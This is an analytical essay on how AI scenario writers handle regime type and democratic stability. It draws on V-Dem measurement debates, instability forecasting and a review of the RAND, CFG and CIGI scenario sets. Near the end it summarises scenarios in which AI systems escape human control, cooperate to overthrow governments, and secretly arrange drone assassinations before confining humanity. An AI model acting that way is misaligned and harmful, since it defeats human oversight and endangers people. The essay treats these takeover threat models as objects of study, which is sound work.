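# Domestic Regime Type and Democratic Stability as Variables in AI Scenarios

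## What are regime type and democratic stability, and how can a scenario vary them?

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over some years and what might follow. Its author works out the consequences of these events without claiming that they will happen. Most AI scenarios vary the speed of technical progress and the behaviour of rival powers but keep domestic politics fixed, with the United States remaining a stable democracy and China a stable one-party state throughout. Those are assumptions about regime type, which is the kind of political order a state has, and stability, which is how likely that order is to last. Political scientists have precise terms for both, and scenario authors have four main ways of handling them.

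### Regimes and how they change

Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* uses a common classification that sorts regimes into four types. In a closed autocracy, such as China, citizens cannot choose either the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections. In an electoral autocracy, they can vote in such elections but lack the freedoms that would make them fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy adds individual rights, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature able to restrain the executive. Countries can move between these types. Cambodia legalized its opposition in the 1990s under heavy international pressure. When the pressure eased, Hun Sen banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) describes this as a return to full-scale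 autocracy.

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of democracy, usually led by elected officials and spread over years. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, stresses that the state itself damages the institutions that sustain democracy. In Nicaragua, backsliding ended in autocracy. Daniel Ortega won back the presidency in 2006. Two years later the authorities stripped one opposition party of its legal status and put a loyalist in charge of another. A packed Supreme Court lifted the ban on re-election in 2009, and in 2018 the government crushed mass protests, leaving hundreds dead.

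Much backsliding now takes the form of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive weakens the courts, legislature, agencies or press that constrain it. Bermeo defines it by its use of legal channels. Each change is made by a vote or by the decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can always claim a mandate. In Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party took power in 2002, a 2010 referendum gave the president the right to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges, and more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months of a 2014 law on judicial appointments. A volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS 2024) also identifies elite collusion as a route to backsliding, one that can erode democracy without concentrating power in one office.

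In competitive authoritarianism, elections are real but incumbents abuse the state to tilt them. Levitsky and Way describe the competition as "real but unfair", and Hungary under Viktor Orbán fits both words. From 2010 his government used its parliamentary supermajority to pack the Constitutional Court, squeeze the opposition out of the media and redraw electoral districts in its own favour. It nevertheless lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party after sixteen years in power, as Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026) records. The new government still has to rebuild democracy, which Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, considers harder than beating Orbán was. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, sees the government pressing ahead with this work despite some stumbles.

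Coups are faster. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. Thailand's army removed Thaksin Shinawatra's elected government in 2006 and kept its promise of new elections, which Thaksin's allies won. When it seized power again in 2014, it made no such promise. In a self-coup, the elected leader suspends the constitution outright to take power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

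### Where a state stands and how likely it is to move

Regime type is the kind of government a state has now. Stability is the probability that the state will still have that kind of government after a stated number of years. A firmly run autocracy can outlast a democracy whose parties regard each other as enemies, so "democratic" does not imply "stable", though the two are easily confused.

Levitsky and Way identified 35 competitive authoritarian regimes in the early 1990s and followed them to 2019. Fifteen democratized, six democratized and then regressed, four became fully authoritarian, and ten stayed as they were. Regime type in 1995 would therefore have been a poor predictor of the next quarter-century. The strength of the state and of the ruling party would have been a better one, because weakness in either makes every kind of regime fragile, including autocracies. In Kyrgyzstan in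 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters brought down an autocrat. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, describe autocracies with working parties, legislatures and courts as the most durable sort, so institutions that look democratic can help an autocracy survive.

Polarization is one warning sign of backsliding in a democracy. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) examines sixteen cases, including the United States, and identifies polarization as a cause, along with the ruler's control of the legislature and a series of small abuses that divide and disorient the opposition. Chance also seems to matter. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an incumbent's attack with similar ones that did not, and finds that the incumbents used much the same tactics in both. Where democracy survived, the incumbents had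 made serious blunders that cost them office.

Type and stability are still correlated. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) found 32 countries whose electoral democracy had clearly declined between 2012 and 2022. Most had started in the middle of the scale, and relatively few in the top quarter. A scenario author can therefore reasonably use type as a first guess at stability, but only as a first guess. A third property is the regime trajectory, the direction in which the regime moves during the story, since two countries with the same score today may be moving in opposite directions.

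### How researchers measure a regime

The best-known scores come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and, as Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, set out, combines an electoral score, P, with a liberal score, L:

Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

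P covers elected officials, clean elections, suffrage, freedom of association and freedom of expression. L is the average of three components: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The first two terms let a high value of P or L make up for a low value of the other. The last term, the product, is small when either is low, which lowers the country's score. The exponent was chosen so that a country with P at 0.5 and L at its maximum of 1 scores exactly 0.5.

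A country with P at 0.8 and L at 0.9 scores about 0.72. If its government then cripples the courts and the legislature, a form of executive aggrandizement, and L falls to 0.6, the score drops to 0.54 without any change in how the country votes. Damage to the electoral machinery, however, may not show until the next vote, because V-Dem rescores election-specific indicators only in election years.

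Most of the underlying indicators come from experts. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the right to investigate the executive, but, as V-Dem explains, judging whether it does so takes knowledge of the case. The project aims for at least five experts on each indicator for each country and year, three of them nationals or permanent residents. It turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials, and keeps the experts' names secret. The experts answer narrow questions, on election violence for instance, usually by choosing a point on a fixed scale, and say how confident they are. A statistical model then estimates how reliable and how strict each expert is. To compare strictness across countries, it uses about 600 experts who rate more than one country, along with ratings of invented cases. V-Dem publishes a best estimate with a range around it.

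Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that this procedure can be trusted to detect backsliding, at least as a global trend. They worry that experts, who read the same alarming news as everyone else, may all have become stricter at once. They therefore looked at facts on which any two informed people would agree. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The number of jailed journalists rose, but the number murdered fell after about 2008. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela became less democratic, but dispute that the world as a whole did.

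Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that supposedly objective indicators also involve hidden judgments and miss the methods that elected autocrats now prefer. They show that Little and Meng's summary index barely correlates with V-Dem's electoral index among the more democratic countries (0.16, against 0.56 among the less democratic), so the two indices measure different things. They also concede that if every expert on a country became stricter in the same years, V-Dem's model would probably not correct for it.

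Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for that bias in an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. If pessimism about the world affects country ratings, this group should have rated their own countries more pessimistically. They did, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a difference that small could be chance. Oddly, the same question made experts measurably more pessimistic about the quality of their country's restaurants. The result is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error still allows an effect of about a tenth of the scale, and a single survey question is a weak substitute for ten years of news coverage.

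Little and Meng make a better argument in their rejoinder. They ask why, if leaders have been dismantling rights and checks, those leaders are not staying in office longer, and they allow that voters may be punishing the attempts. Hungary suggests a further answer. A count of incumbents' wins and losses would show Orbán's party winning several elections in a row, as popular parties in healthy democracies do, and then losing one, but it would not record the packed court. Expert scores are therefore better for measuring slow, legal backsliding in a single country, though an author should quote them with their range and be warier of claims about the whole world. The choice of index can also change the findings considerably. In figures that Pew Research Center (2026) compiled, the United States fell between 2024 and 2025 from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's index but only from 84 to 81 on Freedom House's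 100-point scale.

Some researchers try to combine expert judgment with observable facts. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, predict expert scores from observable facts. Maerz, of the University of Melbourne, proposes having language models assemble referenced evidence for V-Dem's coders to check, because the coders do not currently record the facts behind their scores.

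### Four ways to put a regime into a scenario

A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures built on a shared framework. Its authors pick a few important uncertainties that nobody can settle in advance. Each becomes an axis, a factor whose different values separate one scenario from another from the start. Two axes with two values each give four futures. Henson (2023), in *Nudges from Abroad*, places three stories along three axes, one of which is the strength of American democracy. A branch is a point inside one story, such as a court ruling or a failed safety test, after which the author follows two or more continuations that share the same past.

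A scenario might feature an invented country that, in 2028, is a liberal democracy with an unpopular president and an election due in 2032. In March 2029, one of its companies finishes an AI system that matches human experts at any work done on a computer. This is the story's AI milestone, the capability threshold the plot depends on.

The simplest approach is to hold the regime fixed. In such a scenario, the regulator reviews the AI system, the legislature debates unemployment, and the president leaves office after losing the 2032 election. The author can then vary the technology and see its effects separately from those of political change. But every conclusion assumes that institutions will behave in 2032 as they did in 2028, and readers may not notice this assumption because the scenario never mentions it.

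In the second treatment, the regime is an exogenous axis, meaning that the author sets it and nothing in the story changes it. The author writes the story twice, with the AI system arriving on the same day in both versions. In one, the country is still a liberal democracy in 2029. In the other, it has become an electoral autocracy, and the head of the regulator is the president's former lawyer. Comparing the two shows how the regime affects the outcome, but not whether AI would change the regime, since the author has ruled that out.

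A moderator is a factor that changes how strongly, or in which direction, another factor acts. Suppose the new system has a fault and wipes out a month of pension payments. In the democracy the newspapers have the story within days and the legislature summons the company's chief executive. In the autocracy the newspapers belong to firms that live on government contracts, so nobody prints it, and the fault stays in place until it causes something worse. The same system with the same defect has done more harm under one regime than under the other. In symbols, let A stand for AI capability, R for the regime (0 for democracy, 1 for autocracy) and Y for the outcome of interest:

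Y = a + bA + cR + dAR

One more unit of capability changes the outcome by b in the democracy and by b + d in the autocracy. The regime is a moderator only if d is not zero. If d is zero, the outcome may still be worse by c in the autocracy, but added capability has the same effect in both regimes. The second and third treatments differ here, because an author can put the regime on an axis without specifying d.

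The fourth treatment makes the regime endogenous, meaning that events in the story can change it. Here the president uses the new system to replace officials in the tax office and the interior ministry, including those who would have refused an illegal order. By 2031 the government is ignoring court rulings it dislikes, and the election of 2032 is real but unfair. The story could also run the other way, with the system exposing so much corruption that the president's party collapses and its successors strengthen the courts. Either way, the author has to explain how AI causes the change, and each explanation may be wrong. But only this treatment can explore what AI does to democracy. It also allows feedback, because the regime of 2032 will decide how the country builds and controls the AI of 2033.

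The last three treatments can be combined. An author can start the country at two different points, let the starting point alter what AI does, and let AI move the country from there. Holding the regime fixed excludes all three, and how much that matters depends partly on how long the scenario runs. Legal erosion is usually slow. Knutsen and colleagues saw little global trend in one-year changes but considerable decline over ten years, and V-Dem's liberal index fell by more than 0.18 in a single year only 36 times in 25,464 country-years since 1789. In a scenario that ends in 2031, a fixed regime may be a tolerable simplification if aggrandizement is the only danger, but it also excludes a self-coup, which can happen in one evening.

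## How does general geopolitical foresight handle regime change, and how well can it be forecast?

Foresight studies describe several possible futures to help officials plan, usually without assigning probabilities to them. Forecasting models estimate the chance of a specific event, such as a coup, in a given country and year. Someone writing an AI scenario can use foresight studies to see how others have depicted regime change, and forecasting models to judge whether the change in their scenario is plausible.

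### Regime change in government foresight

One prominent example is *Global Trends 2040* (2021), the seventh in a series that the US National Intelligence Council had published every four years since 1997. The report starts with slow-moving forces such as ageing, climate change, debt and technology, then considers how societies and states might respond. Its five scenarios are based on three uncertainties: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states choose to prioritize. Regime type is not one of these uncertainties, but domestic politics still changes in most of the scenarios as a result of other developments.

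| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead in technology | Trust in democracy recovers; repression and stagnation weaken the Chinese and Russian regimes |
| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules | Polarization paralyses many democracies; China copes better |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade and compete | Each keeps its own system; rivalry eases divisions at home |
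| Separate Silos | Trade and the internet split into blocs | States mix democratic and authoritarian elements |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | The EU and China lead a coalition after a famine | Unrest brings down leaders and regimes |

In the National Intelligence Council's first scenario, technology revives democracy. Research cooperation after the Covid-19 vaccines produces breakthroughs in AI and biotechnology that raise productivity. Governments use the resulting growth to improve public services and fight corruption, which restores trust. Brazil, Indonesia, India and Nigeria then fully embrace democracy. In China, a crackdown on Hong Kong begins a decade of repression that drives scientists abroad and stifles innovation. The scenario therefore treats regime type as endogenous, but the link from growth to trust looks weak even on the council's own evidence. Employment in the rich countries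 of the OECD grew between 2000 and 2018, but the new jobs were split between high-wage and low-wage work, and the council expects such uneven gains to feed discontent.

AI plays a modest part in the National Intelligence Council's report. The council defines artificial general intelligence as a possible future system that matches or exceeds a person's capacity to understand and learn, but none of the report's five scenarios depends on such a system arriving. The report's more specific political claims about AI concern surveillance and faked video. At least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance by 2018, buying it from both Chinese and Western companies. The council thinks digital technology has helped autocracies last by making surveillance cheaper, but has also given their citizens ways to evade surveillance and organize. It does not say which effect will prevail.

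The council's analysis of current trends is more pessimistic about democracy than its scenarios, none of which follows a rich democracy through a breakdown. The council sees a high risk that democratic erosion will continue for at least a decade, and cites a study of 75 democracies in substantial decline since 1994, of which 60 became autocracies. It also expects some autocracies to fall suddenly after years of apparent calm, noting that protests toppled ten authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2017.

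The series stopped in August 2025, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), to which the council belongs, abolished the group that wrote it and rejected a draft of the next edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says the group promoted a partisan agenda and broke professional standards. Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Whichever account is right, an office that answers to the sitting government is badly placed to publish a scenario in which that government dismantles democracy.

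Foreign governments have more freedom to consider a democratic breakdown in the United States. *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a 2024 report by the Canadian government foresight office Policy Horizons Canada, includes an item in which American democratic erosion and unrest escalate into civil war, according to the Houston Herald. About 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight experts rated a list of disruptions for likelihood, impact and timing. In the top ten, as reproduced by KION, "Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth and "Democratic systems break down" tenth, both about six years away. Respondents also judged which other disruptions each one would make more likely. AI scenario authors would do well to ask the same question, because it lets them consider democratic breakdown as both a possible cause and a possible effect. The answers are still opinions, and a guess that something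 is six years away cannot be converted into an annual probability.

### What climate research can lend to AI scenarios

Climate researchers have gone further and put numbers on political institutions. Their five shared storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), describe how societies might develop over this century. In SSP1, the "green road", countries cooperate and invest in health and education. In SSP3, the "rocky road", countries are rivals and institutions are weak. SSP2 continues present trends, SSP4 is highly unequal, and in SSP5 countries grow rich on fossil fuels. Other teams had projected population, income and education for each country in each pathway. *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2020) added projections of governance.

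They started from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine the perceptions of businesses, citizens and experts into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. They averaged the six, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and fitted this equation to data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015:

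Governance = b₁ × ln(GDP per person) + b₂ × higher education + b₃ × gender gap in schooling + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect captures lasting differences between countries, such as culture, that the other variables miss. To project governance to 2100, the researchers put each pathway's income and education figures into the equation and assumed that these lasting differences would fade at a speed chosen to fit the pathway's story. Countries converge by 2130 in SSP1, by 2180 in SSP5, by 2250 in SSP2 and SSP4, and never in SSP3. The gaps between pathways late in the century therefore depend on these assumptions as well as on the data.

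In SSP1, weak governance, defined as a score below the 2015 median, has almost disappeared by 2050. In SSP3, about 3 billion people, 30% of the world's population, still live with it. Governance scores in Nigeria or Somalia could stagnate or triple depending on the pathway, while scores in Germany and Japan stay high and barely differ between pathways. An AI scenario author who used this method unchanged would therefore get the least variation in the rich countries that build much of the technology.

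No country's development declines in any pathway, even in SSP3, and the projections do not allow for damage from climate change. Andrijevic and colleagues point to Syria as a case the model would miss. In a later summary, Andrijevic (2023) concedes that the projections could be too optimistic because the pathways were not designed to capture rapid political deterioration. The projections also measure good governance, which is not the same as democracy, as an average of six scores. If voice and accountability fell by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale while the other five scores held steady, the average would fall by only 0.05.

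The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, already cites the pathways as a reminder to build governance capacity into its AI scenarios, but it does not list regime type among its parameters. A set of AI scenarios could borrow the practice of publishing a numerical path for each country alongside each story, so that different teams can test their ideas against the same political assumptions. For the United States and China, that might be a yearly score on V-Dem's liberal index. The paths would have to be able to fall as well as rise. They would also need steps measured in years, because higher education and gender gaps barely change in the five or ten years a typical AI scenario covers.

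### Forecasting instability

The best-known attempt to forecast the regime changes that the climate pathways leave out comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a panel of academics that the US government has funded since 1994. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied outbreaks of instability worldwide between 1955 and 2003. They defined instability as civil wars, mass killings by the state, and "adverse regime changes", meaning large, abrupt moves away from democracy or the collapse of central authority. They compared each country where instability broke out with three that were stable that year, using data from two years before the outbreak.

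The task force tried many variables, but its final model used only four: regime type, infant mortality (a stand-in for living standards), armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type was the strongest predictor. Full democracies and full autocracies were both fairly safe. The risk was highest in partial democracies with factionalism, where parties built around a region, ethnic group or other narrow interest treat politics as winner-take-all. ESPAS's *What future for democracy in Europe?*, an EU foresight paper, also places the highest risk of civil war in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

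*The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (Vreeland 2008) points out that the Polity index, which the task force used to build its regime categories, relies partly on political violence to place countries in the middle of its scale. A model that uses these categories may therefore be predicting violence from earlier violence. Its forecasts would still be usable, but they would be a poor guide to what would happen if a scenario author changed only the regime.

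The model told unstable countries from stable ones with just over 80% accuracy. Because instability is rare, however, most of the warnings from a model this accurate would be false in practice. If 160 countries are observed for ten years, instability might break out in 30 of the 1,600 country-years. A model that is right 80% of the time about both groups would flag 24 of the 30 outbreaks, but it would also wrongly flag 20% of the 1,570 quiet country-years, or 314. Only 24 of its 338 warnings, about 7%, would come before an outbreak. In the researchers' sample, which had three stable countries for every unstable one, the same accuracy would make 57% of the warnings correct.

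The warnings are still informative, since the risk in this example is 1.9% in an average country-year, about 7% after a warning and about 0.5% without one. An author can use such a model to choose which countries deserve a breakdown scenario, but not to claim that a breakdown is coming. Executive aggrandizement that proceeds one law at a time may also never produce a drop abrupt enough to meet the model's definition of instability.

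### How often democracies break down and recover

Income is the simplest guide to the risk that a democracy will break down. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 1996) uses data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 to calculate how long a democracy could expect to last at each level of income per person, measured in 1985 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries. The approximate annual risk of breakdown is one divided by that expected life in years.

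| Income per person | Expected life of a democracy | Approximate annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 16 years | 6% |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 33 years | 3% |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | 100 years | 1% |
| Above $6,055 | No breakdown observed | See below |

No democracy in the data collapsed at an income above Argentina's in the mid-1970s. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) counts 32 democracies that spent a combined 736 years above that level. The true risk of collapse could still be 0.4% a year, or about 4% over a decade, because at that rate 736 years would pass without a collapse about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is wider than this calculation suggests, because the 736 years come from only 32 countries, many of them allies, during a single period of history.

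*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest between 1950 and 1982. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts worldwide, of which just under half succeeded. Recent coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger fit the link with poverty, but Gabon, where soldiers took power in 2023, is much richer.

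Democratic backsliding is often reversed, according to researchers at V-Dem. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a decline in democracy was closely followed by a recovery. Of all declines in that period, 52% ended this way, as did 73% of those in the past thirty years. In 90% of the U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or higher.

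These figures are compatible with the study that the National Intelligence Council cites, in which 80% of declining democracies became autocracies at some point, because the two measure different things. The U-turn figures also include declines that began in autocracies, and they count a recovery even if it came after a breakdown. A democracy that collapsed in 2012 and recovered by 2020 would count as a breakdown in the study and as a recovery in the U-turn figures. For an AI scenario, the years in between may matter most, since an AI milestone could arrive during them. Recovery may also be temporary. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that most countries that recover start to decline again soon afterwards.

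### Do these rates apply to rich, old democracies with advanced AI?

Hungary was well above the $6,055 income line when Orbán's government packed its courts and tilted its elections. Whether that breaks the historical pattern depends on the definition of breakdown. Przeworski and his colleagues classify a country as a democracy if its rulers can lose elections and leave office when they do. Orbán lost in 2026 and left, so by that standard Hungarian democracy may never have broken down. The record of rich democracies is therefore good evidence that they rarely stop holding contested elections, but much weaker evidence about executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power.

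In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2015) found a large and lasting fall in the risk of a military coup among democracies that survived long enough, but no comparable fall in the risk of a takeover by an elected incumbent. An author writing about an old, rich democracy therefore has good reason to give a coup a very low probability. The same reasoning does not extend to an elected leader who dismantles checks from within, which is the danger usually depicted in scenarios about the United States.

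Fast AI progress creates a further problem because an AI boom would tend to make countries look more stable in these models. Higher income raises the governance score in the climate projections and moves a country into a safer row of the table above, while better medicine lowers infant mortality and with it the task force's estimate of risk. None of the three models includes who receives the new income. Przeworski argues that rich democracies are safe because people who are already comfortable have little to gain by fighting over an election they have lost. If control of the state came to include control of the most capable AI systems, the losers could have far more to lose, and average income would no longer be a good measure of what was at stake. No country in the historical data had such systems, so the data can't be used to work out how much to raise the estimate of risk. An author can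 start from the historical rate but should openly state any adjustment for AI as a separate assumption.

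## Which AI scenario sets vary the political order, and which hold it fixed?

The most detailed recent AI scenario sets do not use regime type as an axis. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, describes eight futures. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tells five stories with two endings each. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) presents five futures from a March 2025 workshop that the Canadian government held with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. In all three sets, American democracy and Chinese Communist Party rule survive in most of the stories, and where either falls, the cause is AI or whoever controls it.

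Two official scenario sets from 2026 vary the speed of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), has four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, has five, from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

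| Set | Date | Axes | US politics | Chinese politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | July 2025 | Centralization of development; geopolitical outcome | Fixed in six scenarios; unrest in one; AIs take over in one | Fixed in six scenarios; AI strengthens the regime in one; AIs take over in one |
| CFG | 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Fixed in eight endings; endogenous in two | Fixed in eight endings; endogenous in two |
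| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2026 | Capability; controllability; number of leading developers | Mostly fixed; endogenous where one faction or company gains control | Same as for the US |
| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | AI progress | Not a defining variable | Not a defining variable |
| GO-Science | July 2026 | From slow AI progress to take-off | Not a defining variable | Not a defining variable |

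### How politics drops out of the design

Pavel and colleagues tested a few draft scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The scenarios concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and differed in whether anyone manages to govern it. The interviewers asked which scenario was most likely, which was best, and what would happen if private companies led development or if the US government took over the computing power needed to train AI. They invited suggestions for other scenarios, but no question in their protocol concerned a change in how the United States or China is governed.

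The team then chose two axes. The first is centralization, meaning whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. Interviewees often named this as important, and governments can influence it, for instance by restricting chip exports. The second is the geopolitical outcome, which has four values: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because its development halts. Combining the two axes gives eight scenarios.

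| Scenario | What happens with AGI | What happens to domestic politics |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The US and its allies deny chips to rivals and pull ahead | Short-term disruption, same institutions |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China reach parity | Both societies change, but no regime does |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to many states, companies and radicals | States lose power to other groups |
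| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | No change |
| The New '90s | The US government directs development and limits its spread | The state keeps its legitimacy |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China takes the lead | Unrest grows in the US; surveillance tightens in China |
| The AGI Coup | AIs escape human control and cooperate | AIs overthrow governments |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China turns to force to stop a permanent US lead | Beijing fears losing control at home |

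The geopolitical axis is unusual because it describes a result. Pavel and colleagues measure it by comparing a country's power before and after AGI. If the United States became an electoral autocracy while pulling ahead of every rival, this axis would classify it as empowered by AGI and put the scenario in the same cell as The New '90s. The team wrote the scenarios for American policymakers, who would probably want to tell those two futures apart.

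The Centre for Future Generations used a more elaborate procedure. Its researchers listed 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. This gave 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with help from 20 outside experts. They present the result along two main axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development.

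The researchers dropped domestic politics when they cut their list of parameters from 25 to nine. The longer list included the US presidential election of November 2024, which they classed as "upstream", meaning that it matters mainly through its effects on other things, such as export controls and the chance of an arms race with China. They dropped public backlash against AI for a similar reason. Leaving out the election is sound only if it has no other important effects. But it can also affect whether a president obeys the courts, which none of the nine parameters covers. The definition of large-scale AI misuse does include changing election outcomes by more than 3%, but no parameter covers what such a change does to the regime.

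Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five trajectories for AI capabilities, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers. From the 30 combinations they chose five, favouring extreme cases that they thought governments had neglected. They list "political context (especially among key AI powers)" among the variables that the scenarios mostly ignore or implicitly assume, and they invite readers to try different values.

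The British government published an earlier set of AI scenarios in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations cites the government's scenarios for 2030 as another use of its own method, which combines parameters and filters the results. GO-Science attributes the 2026 update to more capable AI, rising investment and adoption, and a new geopolitical landscape. It wants the new scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across government, which makes any omission more serious because many departments may repeat it in their plans.

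### Regime type as a secondary variable

Besides their two axes, Pavel and colleagues list several "related variables" that they bring in as needed: the relative benefit of AGI for authoritarian and liberal regimes, the relationship between industry and government, the effect on citizens' well-being, and states' interest in global governance.

In the equation Y = a + bA + cR + dAR, relative benefit corresponds to d, the extra effect that AI capability has in an autocracy. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI serves China's rulers better than it serves American democracy, so d is large. Regime type therefore moderates the effect of AI in this scenario, but the democracy is always the United States and the autocracy is always China. A reader cannot tell whether China wins because it is authoritarian or because it is strong in industrial robotics, which the scenario also mentions. A version with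 an authoritarian United States would help to separate the two explanations. If AGI favours autocracies, that country should gain from it too, and an American president would have a new argument for weakening the courts.

The New '90s rests on an assumption about domestic politics, which Pavel and colleagues state openly, that AGI "assists—or, at minimum, does not undermine—state legitimacy". Stating it fits their method, which draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for listing a plan's assumptions and watching for signs that they are failing. The obvious next step would be a scenario in which this assumption fails. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of the most powerful technology in the world, which is about as much power as any of the eight scenarios gives an elected executive. None of the eight covers what a president might do with that power at home.

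### Where AI does change the political order

In The AGI Coup, the plotters are AIs. Companies rush to build AGI, their safeguards fail, and the systems cooperate until people can no longer switch them off. Pavel and colleagues write that a takeover by military AIs might resemble a classic coup, but that human models of regime change have limited value here. They are right, so past coups are also little help in judging how likely this scenario is. None of the eight scenarios includes a general or president who seizes power with the help of obedient AIs, which would be closer to the historical cases.

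In the CFG set, the political order survives in eight of the ten endings, although American presidents change. In "Unstable pause", a company's chief executive meets a "newly inaugurated" president in July 2031, but no regular inauguration falls between January 2029 and January 2033. A new president could take office that summer only if the previous one had died, resigned or been removed, and no such event appears in the story. This small slip suggests that domestic politics received little attention.

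The main Arms race story is more telling. The president starts a secret AI programme known to only 200 trusted employees and officials. When the secret comes out, Congress holds hearings that reveal very little, and protests have little effect. A programme like this could permanently weaken Congress's control over the executive, but the story moves on to Taiwan without exploring that possibility.

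The two exceptions are the endings of Take-off, in which AI improves itself until it outperforms people at almost everything. In "Loss of control", bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders in early 2032. Emergency elections follow, and every winner wants to build robots faster. In China, the Communist Party leadership falls to a more liberal president, who immediately puts the surveillance state to new uses. AIs with goals of their own turn out to have arranged all this. They then build a single successor, which later confines humanity to comfortable enclaves.

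In "The cognitive revolution," a gentler scenario, people partly withdraw from civic life and AI systems coordinate a de facto world government, regularly consulting humans before making decisions. CFG describes this as democracy evolving. But if consultation has replaced the power to vote a government out, this arrangement would not qualify even as an electoral democracy.

Both endings treat the regime as endogenous, but it changes only after AI has become more powerful than any government. By then, the kind of regime the AI displaces makes little difference. The new leaders in "Loss of control" speed up robot production, but on behalf of the AIs. Neither ending shows the slower feedback in which AI helps an elected leader weaken the courts and the resulting regime then builds and regulates AI differently.

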